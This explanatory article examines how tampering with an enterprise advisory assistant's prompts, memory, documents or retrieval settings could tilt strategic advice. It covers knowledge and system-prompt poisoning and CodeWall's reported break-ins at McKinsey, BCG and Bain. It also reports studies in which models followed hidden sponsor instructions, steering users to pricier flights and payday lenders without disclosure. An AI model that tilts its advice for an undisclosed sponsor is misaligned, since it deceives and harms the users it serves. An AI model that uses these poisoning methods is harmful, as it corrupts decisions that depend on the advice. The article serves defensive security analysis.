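# How tampering with an enterprise AI assistant's configuration could bias strategic advice

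## What an advisory assistant reads before it answers

An advisory assistant is an AI system that staff consult for analysis or recommendations. Companies use such assistants to prepare decisions about markets, suppliers and acquisitions, and consultancies use them to draw on their own past work. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Part of the model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, usually gets the model from a supplier and does not change the weights. The rest comes from the assistant's configuration, which the operator supplies to the model when a question arrives. It includes standing instructions, stored documents, notes from earlier sessions, scoring templates and various settings.

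Tampering, meaning an unauthorised change to the configuration, could tilt strategic advice even if the model stays as the supplier delivered it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works on systems that look things up before answering. The central problem it describes is that an attacker can steer the answer without changing either the model or the prompt that the user sees.

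### From the question to the recommendation

Suppose the strategy team at a water pump manufacturer types "should we enter country A or country B?" The team sees only its question and, some seconds later, a page of argument that ends in a recommendation, but the model receives much more text than the question.

The assistant first reads the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as a helpful and concise financial assistant. The pump maker's version might instruct the model to act as a market-entry analyst, trust internal reports over press coverage and close with a single recommendation. If an internal report and a newspaper disagree about country A's tariffs,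 the instruction to trust internal reports will usually determine which figure the answer uses.

Next the software adds memory, which is the assistant's notes from earlier sessions. One note might record that the team prefers to own its subsidiaries outright. If country B requires a local partner, that note puts B at a disadvantage before the model receives any facts about either market.

The assistant then reads evidence from the company's knowledge base, which holds reports, presentations and market studies. The knowledge base is far too large to hand over whole, so a search step picks out a few passages that look relevant. Engineers call this step retrieval and the whole design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

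The software may also add framework data: the scoring templates, weights, definitions, benchmarks and model analyses that the assistant applies to a business question. For a choice between two countries to enter, this could be a list of weighted criteria, a definition of "political risk" and an older analysis to imitate. Raising the weight on political risk would favor the more stable country, even though the facts about both countries stay the same.

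The model then continues the assembled text, and the continuation is the recommendation. The parts of the text and their order vary between products. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot first adds company material to the user's prompt, a step it calls grounding, then sends the expanded prompt to the model and returns the response to the app. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists emails, files, chats and meetings among the sources, along with the web and anything the user attaches. Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, also searches the firm's documents and cites them in its answers, its technology chief at the time told The Stack.

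The model receives everything the assistant reads, both instructions and evidence, as one run of text. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Operators can mark which text is evidence and which is instruction, and developers can train models to respect the difference, but NIST judges that current measures do not fully protect against every attack technique. The model may therefore treat a sentence in a market study as an instruction.

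### How retrieval chooses its passages

To prepare for retrieval, software cuts each document into passages before anyone asks a question. An embedding model, which is separate from the model that writes the answer, converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When someone asks a question, the same embedding model converts it into a vector, and the search retrieves the few passages whose vectors are closest to it.

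OpenAI's file-search tool splits documents into passages of 800 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of one), and each passage overlaps the next by 400 tokens. A market study of 40,000 tokens thus becomes about a hundred passages. The tool gives the model at most 20 passages, selected from all the documents in the store. Developers can change the defaults, and OpenAI permits passages of 100 to 4,096 tokens. Many systems add a second ranking, in which another model rescores the first results. Microsoft gives 50, 10 or 3 as typical numbers of results kept after this step.

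Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the basic procedure in two lines:

$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k\,\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}$$

$$y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$$

Here *q* is the question, *D* is the collection of documents, *E* is the embedding model and *σ* is a measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Top-*k* keeps the *k* best matches. The model *F* produces the answer *y* from the question, the retrieved passages and the instructions *P*. The supplier controls *F*, while the operator controls *D*, *P* and *k*. Anyone else who can change *D*, *P* or *k* can also change *y*.

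*σ* measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, not whether it is true, current or written in good faith. Suppose *k* is five and the top five passages for the pump maker's question score 0.84, 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.76, with three favouring country B and two favouring country A. Someone then adds a document with a passage in favour of A that scores 0.80. The passage at 0.76, which favoured B, falls to sixth place and out of the prompt, although nobody has deleted anything. The model now has three passages for A and two for B.

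A newly added passage does not necessarily reverse the recommendation, because models do not count passages like votes. How well the passages fit together also matters. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favored evidence that formed a coherent chain of reasoning, a preference that helps a carefully written falsehood as well as a careful report.

Newer systems run several searches for one question. In what Microsoft calls agentic retrieval, the software searches on narrower sub-questions in parallel, re-ranks each set of results and combines the best. The pump maker's question might become separate searches on demand in A, tariffs in B and so on. More searches give both genuine evidence and a planted passage more chances to appear, and the planted passage may need to rank highly in only one of them.

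### Who can change each part

Practice differs from firm to firm. At the pump maker, an ordinary arrangement might look like this:

| Part | Who can normally change it | How often it changes | Whom a change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The team that runs the assistant | A few times a year | Every user of the assistant |
| Memory | The assistant, during or after a session; the user, by editing notes | Weekly or more | One user, or a team that shares memory |
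| Knowledge base | Document owners and anyone with upload or editing rights | Daily | Users whose questions retrieve the document |
| Framework data | The strategy or methods group | About once a year | Every analysis that uses the template |
| Retrieval and tool settings | Administrators | Rarely | Every user of the assistant |
| Model weights (outside the configuration) | The supplier | With each new model version | Every customer on that version |

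*Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, covers several of these rows. It describes adversaries who alter the system prompt, replace knowledge sources or change the settings of connected tools. Such a change outlasts any single agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools) and affects every agent that shares the configuration. One altered sentence in the pump maker's system prompt would affect every market-entry question until somebody noticed it.

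An altered report has a narrower reach, and permissions can narrow it further. According to Microsoft, Copilot uses only material that the signed-in user may open, so a file in a restricted folder cannot affect the answers given to a colleague without access. The knowledge base is still harder to monitor than the prompt. A reviewer could read every edit to a prompt that changes a few times a year, but few companies could have someone read each day's uploads as carefully.

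### Tampering, injection, poisoning and drift

Security specialists distinguish the confidentiality of information, which concerns who can read it, from its integrity, which one definition on NIST's *integrity* glossary page describes as the property that data "has not been altered in an unauthorized manner". A thief who copies the pump maker's market studies breaches confidentiality but does not make the advice worse. Changing one weight in the scoring template breaches integrity, possibly without a single file being taken, and monitoring that looks for large outward transfers of data would miss it. For generative AI, NIST describes an integrity violation as interference that makes a system fall short of its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. It adds that attackers can exploit the trust that businesses place in these systems for research.

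Tampering overlaps with prompt injection. Tampering is an unauthorised change to the assistant's configuration, while prompt injection uses hidden instructions in a message or document, which the model follows as if the operator or user had given them. If a user pastes an email containing such instructions into the chat, that is prompt injection, but the configuration is unchanged. An intruder who rewrites the system prompt has tampered with the assistant and has no need to hide anything from the model. An attacker does both by adding a document with hidden instructions to the knowledge base, or by planting a lasting preference in the assistant's notes, a tactic that MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes.

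Knowledge poisoning means adding or altering documents in the knowledge base to change the assistant's answers in the way the attacker wants. NIST classifies it as a form of indirect prompt injection because both depend on controlling material that the model takes in while running. The terms are worth keeping separate for strategic advice, because a poisoned market study may contain a false growth figure but no instructions, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry covers both misleading content and embedded instructions.

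Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds or changes samples in the data the model learns from. The effect is stored in the model's weights, so restoring the pump maker's documents and prompts to a clean copy would not remove it. Conversely, if the attacker had edited only the scoring template, even the most thorough inspection of the weights would not reveal the change.

An assistant's advice can drift by accident, without an attacker. It may switch from favouring country B to favouring country A because a market study has gone out of date, an administrator has reworded an instruction for clarity, or the supplier has replaced the model with a newer version. To the strategy team, accidental drift can look the same as tampering, so telling the two apart requires a record of who changed what and who approved it.

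### What an attacker might want, and what access it takes

A supplier might want the assistant to rank its products above competitors' whenever staff ask for a shortlist. Someone who opposes an acquisition, inside the company or outside it, might want the target to look riskier than it is. A rival already established in country A might want the pump maker to choose B. All three would be attacks on integrity. An attacker could also target availability by making the assistant refuse or fail to answer, but users notice an outage and turn to other sources.

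These attackers differ in how much they know about the question. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on a fixed set of known questions from attacks on a broad range of future ones, such as any question about a given company or topic. The rival in country A would make the second kind of attack, since it cannot know how the strategy team will word its request. In the survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers cover such open-ended targets, including work on extracting documents in bulk, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers do.

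What an attacker can attempt depends on their access. Write access to the database behind the assistant gives an attacker the most power. If the operator keeps prompts, documents and templates in one place, a single intrusion reaches all of them, and the intruder can delete evidence for country B as well as add evidence for country A. An insider can change less but doesn't need to break in. The methods group, for example, may edit the scoring template as part of its job, and an edit counts as tampering when nobody authorised that particular change.

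An attacker with less access may be able to submit only one document. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies an attacker who adds a single document for each target question, cannot modify or delete anything else, and does not know the victim's retrieval system or model. It expressly leaves open whether a real deployment would grant even that much access. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) counts anyone who can edit a company wiki or add a file to a collection with many contributors as a capable attacker. Both can be right, because companies differ. A knowledge base that takes in supplier proposals or public web pages is open to outsiders by design, unlike one that holds only reviewed reports.

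An attacker may need even less access. Tran and colleagues describe an experiment, MINJA, in which the attacker planted records in an agent's memory just by sending it queries. Technical knowledge also matters. *TriShieldRAG* notes that an attacker who knows the embedding model could tune a document to rank higher, but its evaluation leaves out this stronger attacker. A company's own engineer might well know which embedding model the assistant uses, so tests with an outsider who lacks this knowledge may understate what an insider could do.

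An attacker with any of these kinds of access must also decide how much to bias the recommendation. If the assistant recommended country A because country B has no electricity, somebody would check, and might find the planted document. A shift from narrowly favoring B to narrowly favoring A wouldn't prompt that check, because competent analysts disagree about such close choices anyway. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker chooses an incorrect answer to each question in advance, so a tester can see immediately whether the attack worked. The pump maker can't test its assistant's advice this way because it has no known correct answer for which country to choose.

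Planted text, like a biased answer, is harder to detect when it is subtle. Xu and colleagues point out that many defences look for anomalies, and that fluent documents which fit in with the rest of the collection contain few. Tran and colleagues observe that text an attacker has optimised hard for retrieval often reads unnaturally, so people and filters catch it more easily.

However, a small tilt changes only decisions that were already close. If country B is better by a wide margin, a modest push towards A achieves nothing. An outsider may also never learn whether the push made a difference. The method therefore better suits a supplier who would profit from a slight advantage across a hundred purchases than an opponent who needs one particular deal to fail.

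## How outsiders reached the AI platforms of three consultancies

In 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, published accounts of breaking into AI platforms at three large consultancies, McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* appeared on 9 March, *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* on 31 March and *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* on 13 April. CodeWall says it gained write access to a database behind each platform. Write access gives an attacker the most power over an advisory assistant. CodeWall does not say that it changed any data or instructions at the three firms.

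CodeWall sells an AI agent that finds and exploits weaknesses in a company's systems without a person directing each step, and all three accounts end by inviting companies to try it. CodeWall therefore gains if the break-ins sound serious, and it is the only source for most of the figures on what it reached.

### McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey launched its AI platform, Lilli, in 2023. By CodeWall's figures, more than 70 per cent of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees had adopted it and sent it over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's agent began probing the platform with McKinsey's domain name and no login.

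The agent found public documentation for Lilli's programming interface, through which the platform accepts requests from other software. The documentation listed more than 200 addresses for these requests, and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to a database. Lilli's software handled the text of each query safely, but it copied the labels sent with the text straight into its database command, so an outsider could send a label that the database would run as a command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is among the oldest known on the web. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire live database behind the service. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the AI usage cost $20.

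Lilli had been running for more than two years by then, and McKinsey's own scanners had not found the flaw. A widely used free scanner that CodeWall tried also missed it. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, says this is because most testing tools try hostile values but do little to test the field names that accompany them. Kiledjian took no part in the testing, had no access to McKinsey's findings, and criticizes much else in CodeWall's account, but considers this part technically sound.

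The database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, about subjects including strategy, client work and acquisitions. CodeWall also counted 57,000 user accounts, 384,000 AI assistants and 94,000 workspaces. It reports names and download addresses for 728,000 files but doesn't say that it opened them. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, which relays Financial Times reporting, likewise refers to the names of documents. A second flaw exposed individual employees' search histories because the platform returned records without checking whether the requester was allowed to see them.

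Two other finds directly concern Lilli's configuration. The agent found 95 prompt and model configurations across 12 types of model, which showed how McKinsey had instructed its models, what limits it had set and which models it had trained further for its own use. It also found 3.68 million document passages, which CodeWall calls the entire knowledge base, in "a database anyone could read". CodeWall lists both finds under the wider systems the agent explored, separately from the contents of the database it had entered through the search flaw. CodeWall claims that outsiders could read the passages, but does not specifically claim that they could have edited them or added new ones.

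CodeWall says that McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database that the agent could write to, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command and without releasing any new software. The attacker might, for example, have skewed financial models and risk assessments, made Lilli slip confidential information into its answers, or removed its safety instructions. CodeWall describes its testing as "verification-only", meaning that it took only as much access as it needed to confirm each flaw, assess its reach and document it. It reports no edits to any prompt, so the episode doesn't show how much a rewritten prompt would have changed Lilli's advice.

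CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. On 2 March the firm's head of information security replied and asked for detailed evidence. According to CodeWall, McKinsey closed the open addresses the same day, took a development environment offline and removed the documentation from public view. CodeWall published a week later.

In a statement dated 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It added that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had "identified no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

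### BCG's X Portal

To help choose its next target, CodeWall gave its agent data on the reaction to its first article and asked which companies were likely to have the same problems. The agent suggested BCG, and on 12 March it found an opening in the X Portal, the site that brings together BCG's data, analytics and AI tools.

As at McKinsey, the agent found the platform's interface documentation on the open web. The documentation listed 372 addresses, most of which required a login. One accepted database commands from anyone and returned the results, so the agent did not need to hide a command in an ordinary request. CodeWall describes that address as an internal tool for analysts that BCG had left exposed to the internet.

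The tool led to a data warehouse, a large database for analysis, which CodeWall says held 3.17 trillion rows. BCG had licensed much of the content from suppliers, including 553 million individual job histories and 7.8 billion pay benchmarks by job title, company, place and year. Another 201 billion rows held workforce data for analyzing acquisition targets. The warehouse also held data from a trial in which a small OpenAI model researched and classified more than 26,000 companies. Records about BCG's own staff showed which client cases 399 members of its data-science division worked on.

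The account behind the tool had full write privileges. CodeWall says an attacker could have altered pay figures or acquisition data and so corrupted the inputs to BCG's advice. CodeWall does not report gaining access to a system prompt or a store of document passages at BCG, so this case mainly concerns the data behind an analysis rather than an assistant's instructions. Suppose the pump manufacturer from the earlier examples asked a consultancy to assess a company it might buy, and someone had inflated the warehouse's figure for engineers leaving that company. The company would look unstable to any analyst who used the warehouse, whether or not an AI system wrote the assessment. Apart from the classification trial, CodeWall doesn't say which AI tools, if any, drew on these tables.

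CodeWall notified BCG on the day it discovered the flaw. On 14 March, BCG acknowledged the notification, received the full evidence and fixed the flaw. Before publishing, CodeWall sent BCG several drafts over a week and says it incorporated the firm's feedback. BCG declined to comment for the article.

BCG's review makes gross errors in CodeWall's account less likely, because BCG had a chance to object to them. The review is only weak support for any particular figure, because CodeWall does not say what BCG asked it to change.

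### Bain's Pyxis

Pyxis is a platform for studying competitors through data on what consumers buy. OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* reports that part of Bain's private equity practice uses it to assess companies before an investment. Users can ask a built-in chatbot about the data.

Bain had left a username and password in the code its website sends to every visitor's browser. The agent found them within 18 minutes and logged in. It then found an address that passed commands through to the production database, as at McKinsey. The account that ran those commands had far more rights than a chatbot's data service would seem to need. CodeWall reports hundreds of permissions and roles, with read and write access across 11 databases.

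It gave access to 159 billion rows of consumer transactions, with pseudonyms in place of the buyers' names, and 9,989 conversations with the chatbot. In some of the conversations, staff at Bain's clients asked about their competitors. One person asked how many customers a company had lost to another.

The agent could also read the chatbot's system prompt, which was 18,621 characters long (roughly 3,000 words) and contained Bain's methods for Pyxis reports, analytical frameworks, and a description of how the databases were organised. According to CodeWall, anyone with a login could read the prompt in the data attached to a conversation. CodeWall does not say that the agent could change the prompt, or whether Bain kept it in one of the 11 databases.

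Reading the chatbot's prompt would help an attacker bias its advice, even if nobody could edit the prompt. The methods in it could show which measures the chatbot relies on, and the description of the databases could show where those measures are stored. With write access to the data, the attacker could then alter a handful of important figures out of billions. CodeWall does not report trying this.

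An intruder could have kept access to Bain's platform in two ways. One part of the interface allowed anyone who had got in to create accounts and alter Bain's staff directory. The platform's activity log also contained 36,869 login tokens, each valid for a year, which would have let an attacker act as the employees they belonged to. Changing the exposed password would not have removed an intruder who had already used either route. Even if a company restored its data after tampering, an intruder who still had access could make the same change again.

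CodeWall says it began work on Bain on 12 March and first contacted the firm on 17 March. Bain replaced the website code and changed the password on 18 March, and fixed the remaining flaws on 19 March. According to *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, a summary of a Financial Times report, Bain said it had investigated immediately, brought in outside specialists, resolved the issue quickly and added protections. Bain also disagreed with how CodeWall described the platform and the size of the problem.

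### What CodeWall claims an attacker could have changed

The three break-ins sound alike, but CodeWall's claims about the material behind the advice differ from firm to firm.

| Material | McKinsey's Lilli | BCG's X Portal | Bain's Pyxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Readable; an attacker could have rewritten them | No claim | Readable |
| Document passages | 3.68 million, readable | No claim | No claim |
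| Business and reference data | Research and frameworks among the readable passages | Pay and acquisition data, readable and writable | Transaction data, with write access across 11 databases |
| Conversations | 46.5 million messages in a writable database | No claim | 9,989, readable |

Lilli is the only one of the three assistants whose instructions CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten. Other people have claimed more than CodeWall does. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted in The Stack, spoke of "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall's figure of 95 covers prompts and model configurations together, and CodeWall does not say how many of them were prompts in the writable database.

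### How far the public record supports the claims

McKinsey has confirmed that Lilli had a real vulnerability, but the scale of the access is less certain. Kiledjian's main criticism of CodeWall's article on Lilli is that it blurs what the agent could have reached, what it accessed and what it extracted. The distinction matters for a figure such as 46.5 million messages, because an attacker could get that total by copying every message or by running a single command that counts the database's rows without showing their contents.

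CodeWall published no screenshots of Lilli, no record of the exact requests it sent and no hashes (digital fingerprints that would let others match a copied record to the original). Kiledjian therefore cannot tell whether the totals count records the agent retrieved or come from some other indication of the database's size. He also doubts the two-hour timeline because this form of injection usually extracts data slowly, although he accepts that detailed error messages could have sped it up. The Bain article does include a screenshot of the Pyxis dashboard, which supports the claim that the agent logged in but can't show what the account could do in the databases behind the dashboard.

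D'Angelo reaches a similar judgement in a second outside analysis, *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. He is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. He finds that the public record supports the general outline of the incident but does not independently prove every row count or step.

CodeWall's version has some indirect support. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the article before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey saw the claims about write access and prompts and let them appear. However, only Price has described this review, and McKinsey may have had reasons to avoid a public argument with the people who found its flaw.

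CodeWall's account and McKinsey's statement can both be true, as Kiledjian points out. CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could have accessed, while McKinsey describes what its investigators found about access to one class of information. An agent that counted the messages, looked at a few employee records and stopped would fit both accounts.

Neither account establishes whether anyone altered Lilli's prompts before McKinsey closed the flaw. McKinsey's statement does not mention prompts, and the reply it emailed to The Stack uses almost the same words. Its finding concerns the confidentiality of client information, so it would still be accurate if an intruder had damaged the assistant's integrity by rewriting an instruction without opening any client material. Bain's reported reply does not say whether anyone altered Pyxis's prompts either. The investigators may well have compared the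 prompts with earlier copies and found nothing wrong without this being published, since a company has no duty to publish every check it makes. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a prompt.

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for over two years. If the flaw existed for all that time, other people could have found it too. Kiledjian calls the nine days between discovery and publication a short time to rule out earlier use by someone else. Ruling it out would require checking the record of past changes, and he rejects as too absolute CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no log trail.

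Kiledjian also asks whether CodeWall had permission. McKinsey has a public policy for people who report vulnerabilities, but he found no confirmation that it covered Lilli's live systems. Price says in The Stack that following the policy amounted to explicit authorisation. The dispute leaves unclear how much testing McKinsey had agreed to, but it does not affect whether the flaw existed.

Several public databases and summaries have since repeated the Lilli case, sometimes without CodeWall's or McKinsey's qualifications. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states that "no client data was compromised", whereas McKinsey had said only that it found no evidence of access. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* files the case under a heading about an agent that breaches the "prompt layer",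 which could be misread as saying that the agent changed the prompts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* attributes the claims to CodeWall, but the only report it lists is CodeWall's own article, so a reader who finds the case in several places may still have only CodeWall's account.

CodeWall emphasizes that it found critical flaws at all three firms. But its agent picked BCG and Bain because it expected them to resemble McKinsey, and CodeWall does not say how many other companies it tested without success. The three cases show that well-funded firms can leave such platforms open to outsiders, but they don't show what share of companies have done so.

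### Why ordinary web flaws could reach the advice

An address that requires no login, a command open to injection and a password in public code are all common mistakes that don't involve a language model. D'Angelo classes the Lilli case as an application security failure, and Kiledjian calls the label "AI platform hack" effective marketing. Both still take the possible effect on the assistant seriously because of where its instructions appear to have been stored.

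In an older system, such as a website that searches a consultancy's reports, an intruder who gets into the database can read the reports and perhaps alter them. But the program code determines how the site works, and developers usually change that code through a separate process, often with a review before each release. To change how the site works, the intruder would normally have to break into that process as well.

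An advisory assistant can remove this separation. Its system prompt is text, so a company can store it in the same database as user accounts and chat messages. This lets the team that runs the assistant reword an instruction without waiting for a software release, but it also lets anyone else who can write to the database do the same. If the pump manufacturer stored its prompt this way, an intruder could use the flaw that exposed the chat messages to change the instruction on how to weigh political risk. The program would then fetch the altered prompt for the next question, just as it had fetched the original.

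D'Angelo extends the point beyond prompts. If the database also stores the rules that direct questions to different models, the retrieval settings and the access permissions, a write to any of them can alter an answer. Lilli's retrieval process had several steps that might be open to such changes. McKinsey's technology chief at the time told The Stack in early 2025 that the assistant combined search by meaning with keyword search and used descriptive labels that an OpenAI model had written for the documents. A second model re-ranked the results, and McKinsey's own relevance check filtered them before Lilli composed an answer. In such a system, someone could push a report about country B down the ranking by changing its label, without editing its text. CodeWall does not say whether it could have changed Lilli's labels.

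An edit's reach also depends on how many people share the instruction. If Lilli's 500,000 monthly prompts were divided evenly among the 95 configurations, each would shape more than 5,000 answers a month. Real use is surely less even, so an edit to a popular configuration would affect many more answers, and an edit to a rarely used one might affect almost none.

Access to the chat messages and search histories in the same database would also make an attacker's job easier. The attacker could look up what the strategy team was asking, write an instruction that applied only to that subject, and read later conversations to see whether the recommendation had changed. CodeWall says it could read Lilli's messages and could have rewritten Lilli's prompts, but it does not describe combining these abilities.

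CodeWall claims that McKinsey used a shared database, and McKinsey's statement neither confirms nor denies this. D'Angelo and Kiledjian both write "if" when they discuss it. Their argument about the design holds even if the claim is false, since any operator that keeps prompts, user records and reference material behind one set of permissions takes the same risk. Separate storage helps only if the permissions are separate too. CodeWall says that Bain's data was spread over 11 databases and that a single account could write to all of them.

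## Altering the assistant's instructions

Experiments on other assistants give some idea of how much a changed instruction alters the advice, which the break-in at Lilli does not show. In the most informative ones, researchers used the system prompt to ask the model to favour a sponsor, then counted how often it recommended the sponsor's product.

### Why one instruction reaches so many answers

The model receives the system prompt and the user's question as one run of text, but developers train it to follow the system prompt when the two conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking instructions by source and using examples of conflict to train models to ignore the lower-ranked ones. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues attribute the effect of the sponsorship requests they tested to the system prompt's privileged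 position.

Operators need their instructions to outrank users' instructions, because otherwise any customer could persuade a bank's chatbot to ignore its rules. But the model ranks an instruction by its position in the text and cannot check who wrote it, so an intruder who edits the system prompt gets the operator's rank. Training that makes the system prompt harder for users to override also protects the intruder's changes.

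The assistant receives the system prompt with every question, so an instruction about how to weigh political risk applies whenever the subject comes up, including in questions the intruder never thought of.

An analyst who doubts a recommendation for country A can check the figures in the reports the assistant cites, but users can't see the instruction that determined how the model weighed those figures against each other either.

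An attacker does not always have to break into a company's database to change its prompts. Some operators download ready-made system prompts from public marketplaces, and *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2026) studies how an attacker could write such a prompt so that the assistant misbehaves only under certain conditions. Other operators use a prompt optimiser, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and uses scores for the results to improve it. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who falsified this feedback could raise the success rate of attacks by up to 48 percentage points on HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests. Planting queries alone had much less effect. The experiment measured harmful output, not biased advice, but the method is relevant to both because the attacker does not need to edit the prompt directly.

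Some products also load other files into the system prompt. Cisco found that one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, put the first 200 lines of its memory files there. Anyone who could edit those files could therefore write part of the system prompt.

### Guo and Cai's definition and tests

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, gave this kind of tampering a name and a definition. An attacker poisons a system prompt by altering it so that the model's responses to later users differ from those the original would have produced. If *P* is the original prompt, *P′* the altered one, *q* a user's question and *F* the model, the condition amounts to

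$$F(q, P') \neq F(q, P)$$

This is a weak condition, because any change in the output satisfies it. If the assistant used to write that demand in country B was "growing quickly" and now writes "growing fast", the condition is met. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt can differ. The definition identifies a kind of attack but doesn't establish whether an attack did any harm.

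For strategic advice, a more useful measure is the change in how often the assistant recommends a given option:

$$\Delta = \Pr(A \mid q, P') - \Pr(A \mid q, P)$$

Suppose the pump manufacturer asks its market-entry question 100 times under each prompt. If the assistant recommends country A 40 times under the original and 65 under the altered version, Δ is 0.25. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) also treats hidden commercial influence as a shift in probabilities, and warns that a neutral baseline for measuring the shift is hard to define. A company that suspects tampering can define one more easily, because it can use the last approved prompt if it kept a copy.

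Guo and Cai tried several ways of poisoning a prompt. The simplest is to tell the model directly to answer in a certain way. An attacker can also include sample questions with wrong answers, since models tend to continue patterns in their prompt. A third method is to include a worked solution with a reasoning error, which the model then imitates on new questions.

All of these have counterparts in strategy work. In the pump maker's prompt, a direct instruction might be a rule to prefer the larger market. Misleading examples might be short accounts of past decisions in which the larger market was always the right choice. Faulty reasoning might be a model analysis that counts the cost of a local partner twice. A reviewer would probably find the faulty reasoning hardest to spot, because operators have good reasons to put worked analyses in a prompt and the error may be in one line of a long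 calculation.

The tests covered five models, including some that reason at length before answering, on tasks such as classification and logic. Guo and Cai report that the poisoning worked without a jailbreak (a trick to get round a model's safety training) and remained effective when users asked the model to reason step by step. It also reduced the benefit of techniques that normally improve answers, such as retrieval. An assistant with a poisoned prompt may therefore give a bad answer even when it retrieves sound documents.

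The size of the effect on advice is hard to estimate from these results. The October 2025 version of the paper rates effectiveness in grades, which can't be converted into a share of changed answers. The tasks also have correct answers, unlike a choice between two countries. That difference could make advice easier or harder to bias. A close judgement should be easier to change than a factual answer, because the model does not have to contradict anything in front of it. But a long strategic answer gives the model more room to include opposing evidence.

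### How often models favoured a sponsor

Flight recommendations are closer to business advice. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up a travel-booking assistant whose system prompt named sponsoring airlines and asked the model to prioritise them. They worded the request as a suggestion that the model was free to decline. When the user asked for help choosing a flight, the model had two options, a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

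Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. A company's exposure to a tampered prompt therefore depends partly on which model it buys, since one assistant might mostly follow a suggestion in its instructions that another would mostly ignore.

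Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times on each of twelve models. Two were OpenAI models from the original study, and the other ten were open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700, with comparable schedules. Rates ranged from 17 per cent for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B.

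That last model dates from February 2026, and Qwen3.6-35B, which recommended the sponsored flight in 73 per cent of trials, dates from April. They are the newest official releases that Maier and colleagues identify, and they had the two highest rates of the twelve models. Newer models therefore don't necessarily resist such a request better. Both are far smaller than the flagship models that large companies tend to buy, and neither study covers the flagships released in the summer and autumn of 2026.

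In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models mostly tilted their advice without lying about the flights, so a user who checked each factual statement would have found little to correct. When Grok 4.1 brought up a sponsored alternative, it described that flight in more flattering terms 96 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89 per cent of such cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to mention the sponsorship, although it was also among those least inclined to recommend the sponsor.

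Some models followed the operator even when the harm to the user was plain. Maier and colleagues told a general assistant that three payday lenders were its sponsors, asked it to promote them, and had a user describe money troubles. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a search for the lenders' names and similar phrases, so they include a few replies that mentioned a lender only to advise against it. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that error at below 2 per cent.

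In one series with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues found that the user's wealth affected flight recommendations far more than the booking site's commission did. At a commission of 1 per cent, the model recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight to a user with $500 in 15 per cent of trials, and to a user with $200,000 in 93 per cent. Raising the commission to 20 per cent changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. The model apparently tended to recommend the sponsored flight when the user could afford it.

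A company planning to enter a foreign market can also afford the more expensive option. Neither study tested whether the pattern carries over to business advice. If it does, an assistant at a large firm would be less likely to resist an instruction to favour a costly supplier than one that serves students.

Maier and colleagues did not ask the models the same question without a sponsorship, so GPT-4o's 45 per cent does not measure Δ. Most of it probably comes from the instruction, since the other flight cost about half as much. With 100 trials, the figure also has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

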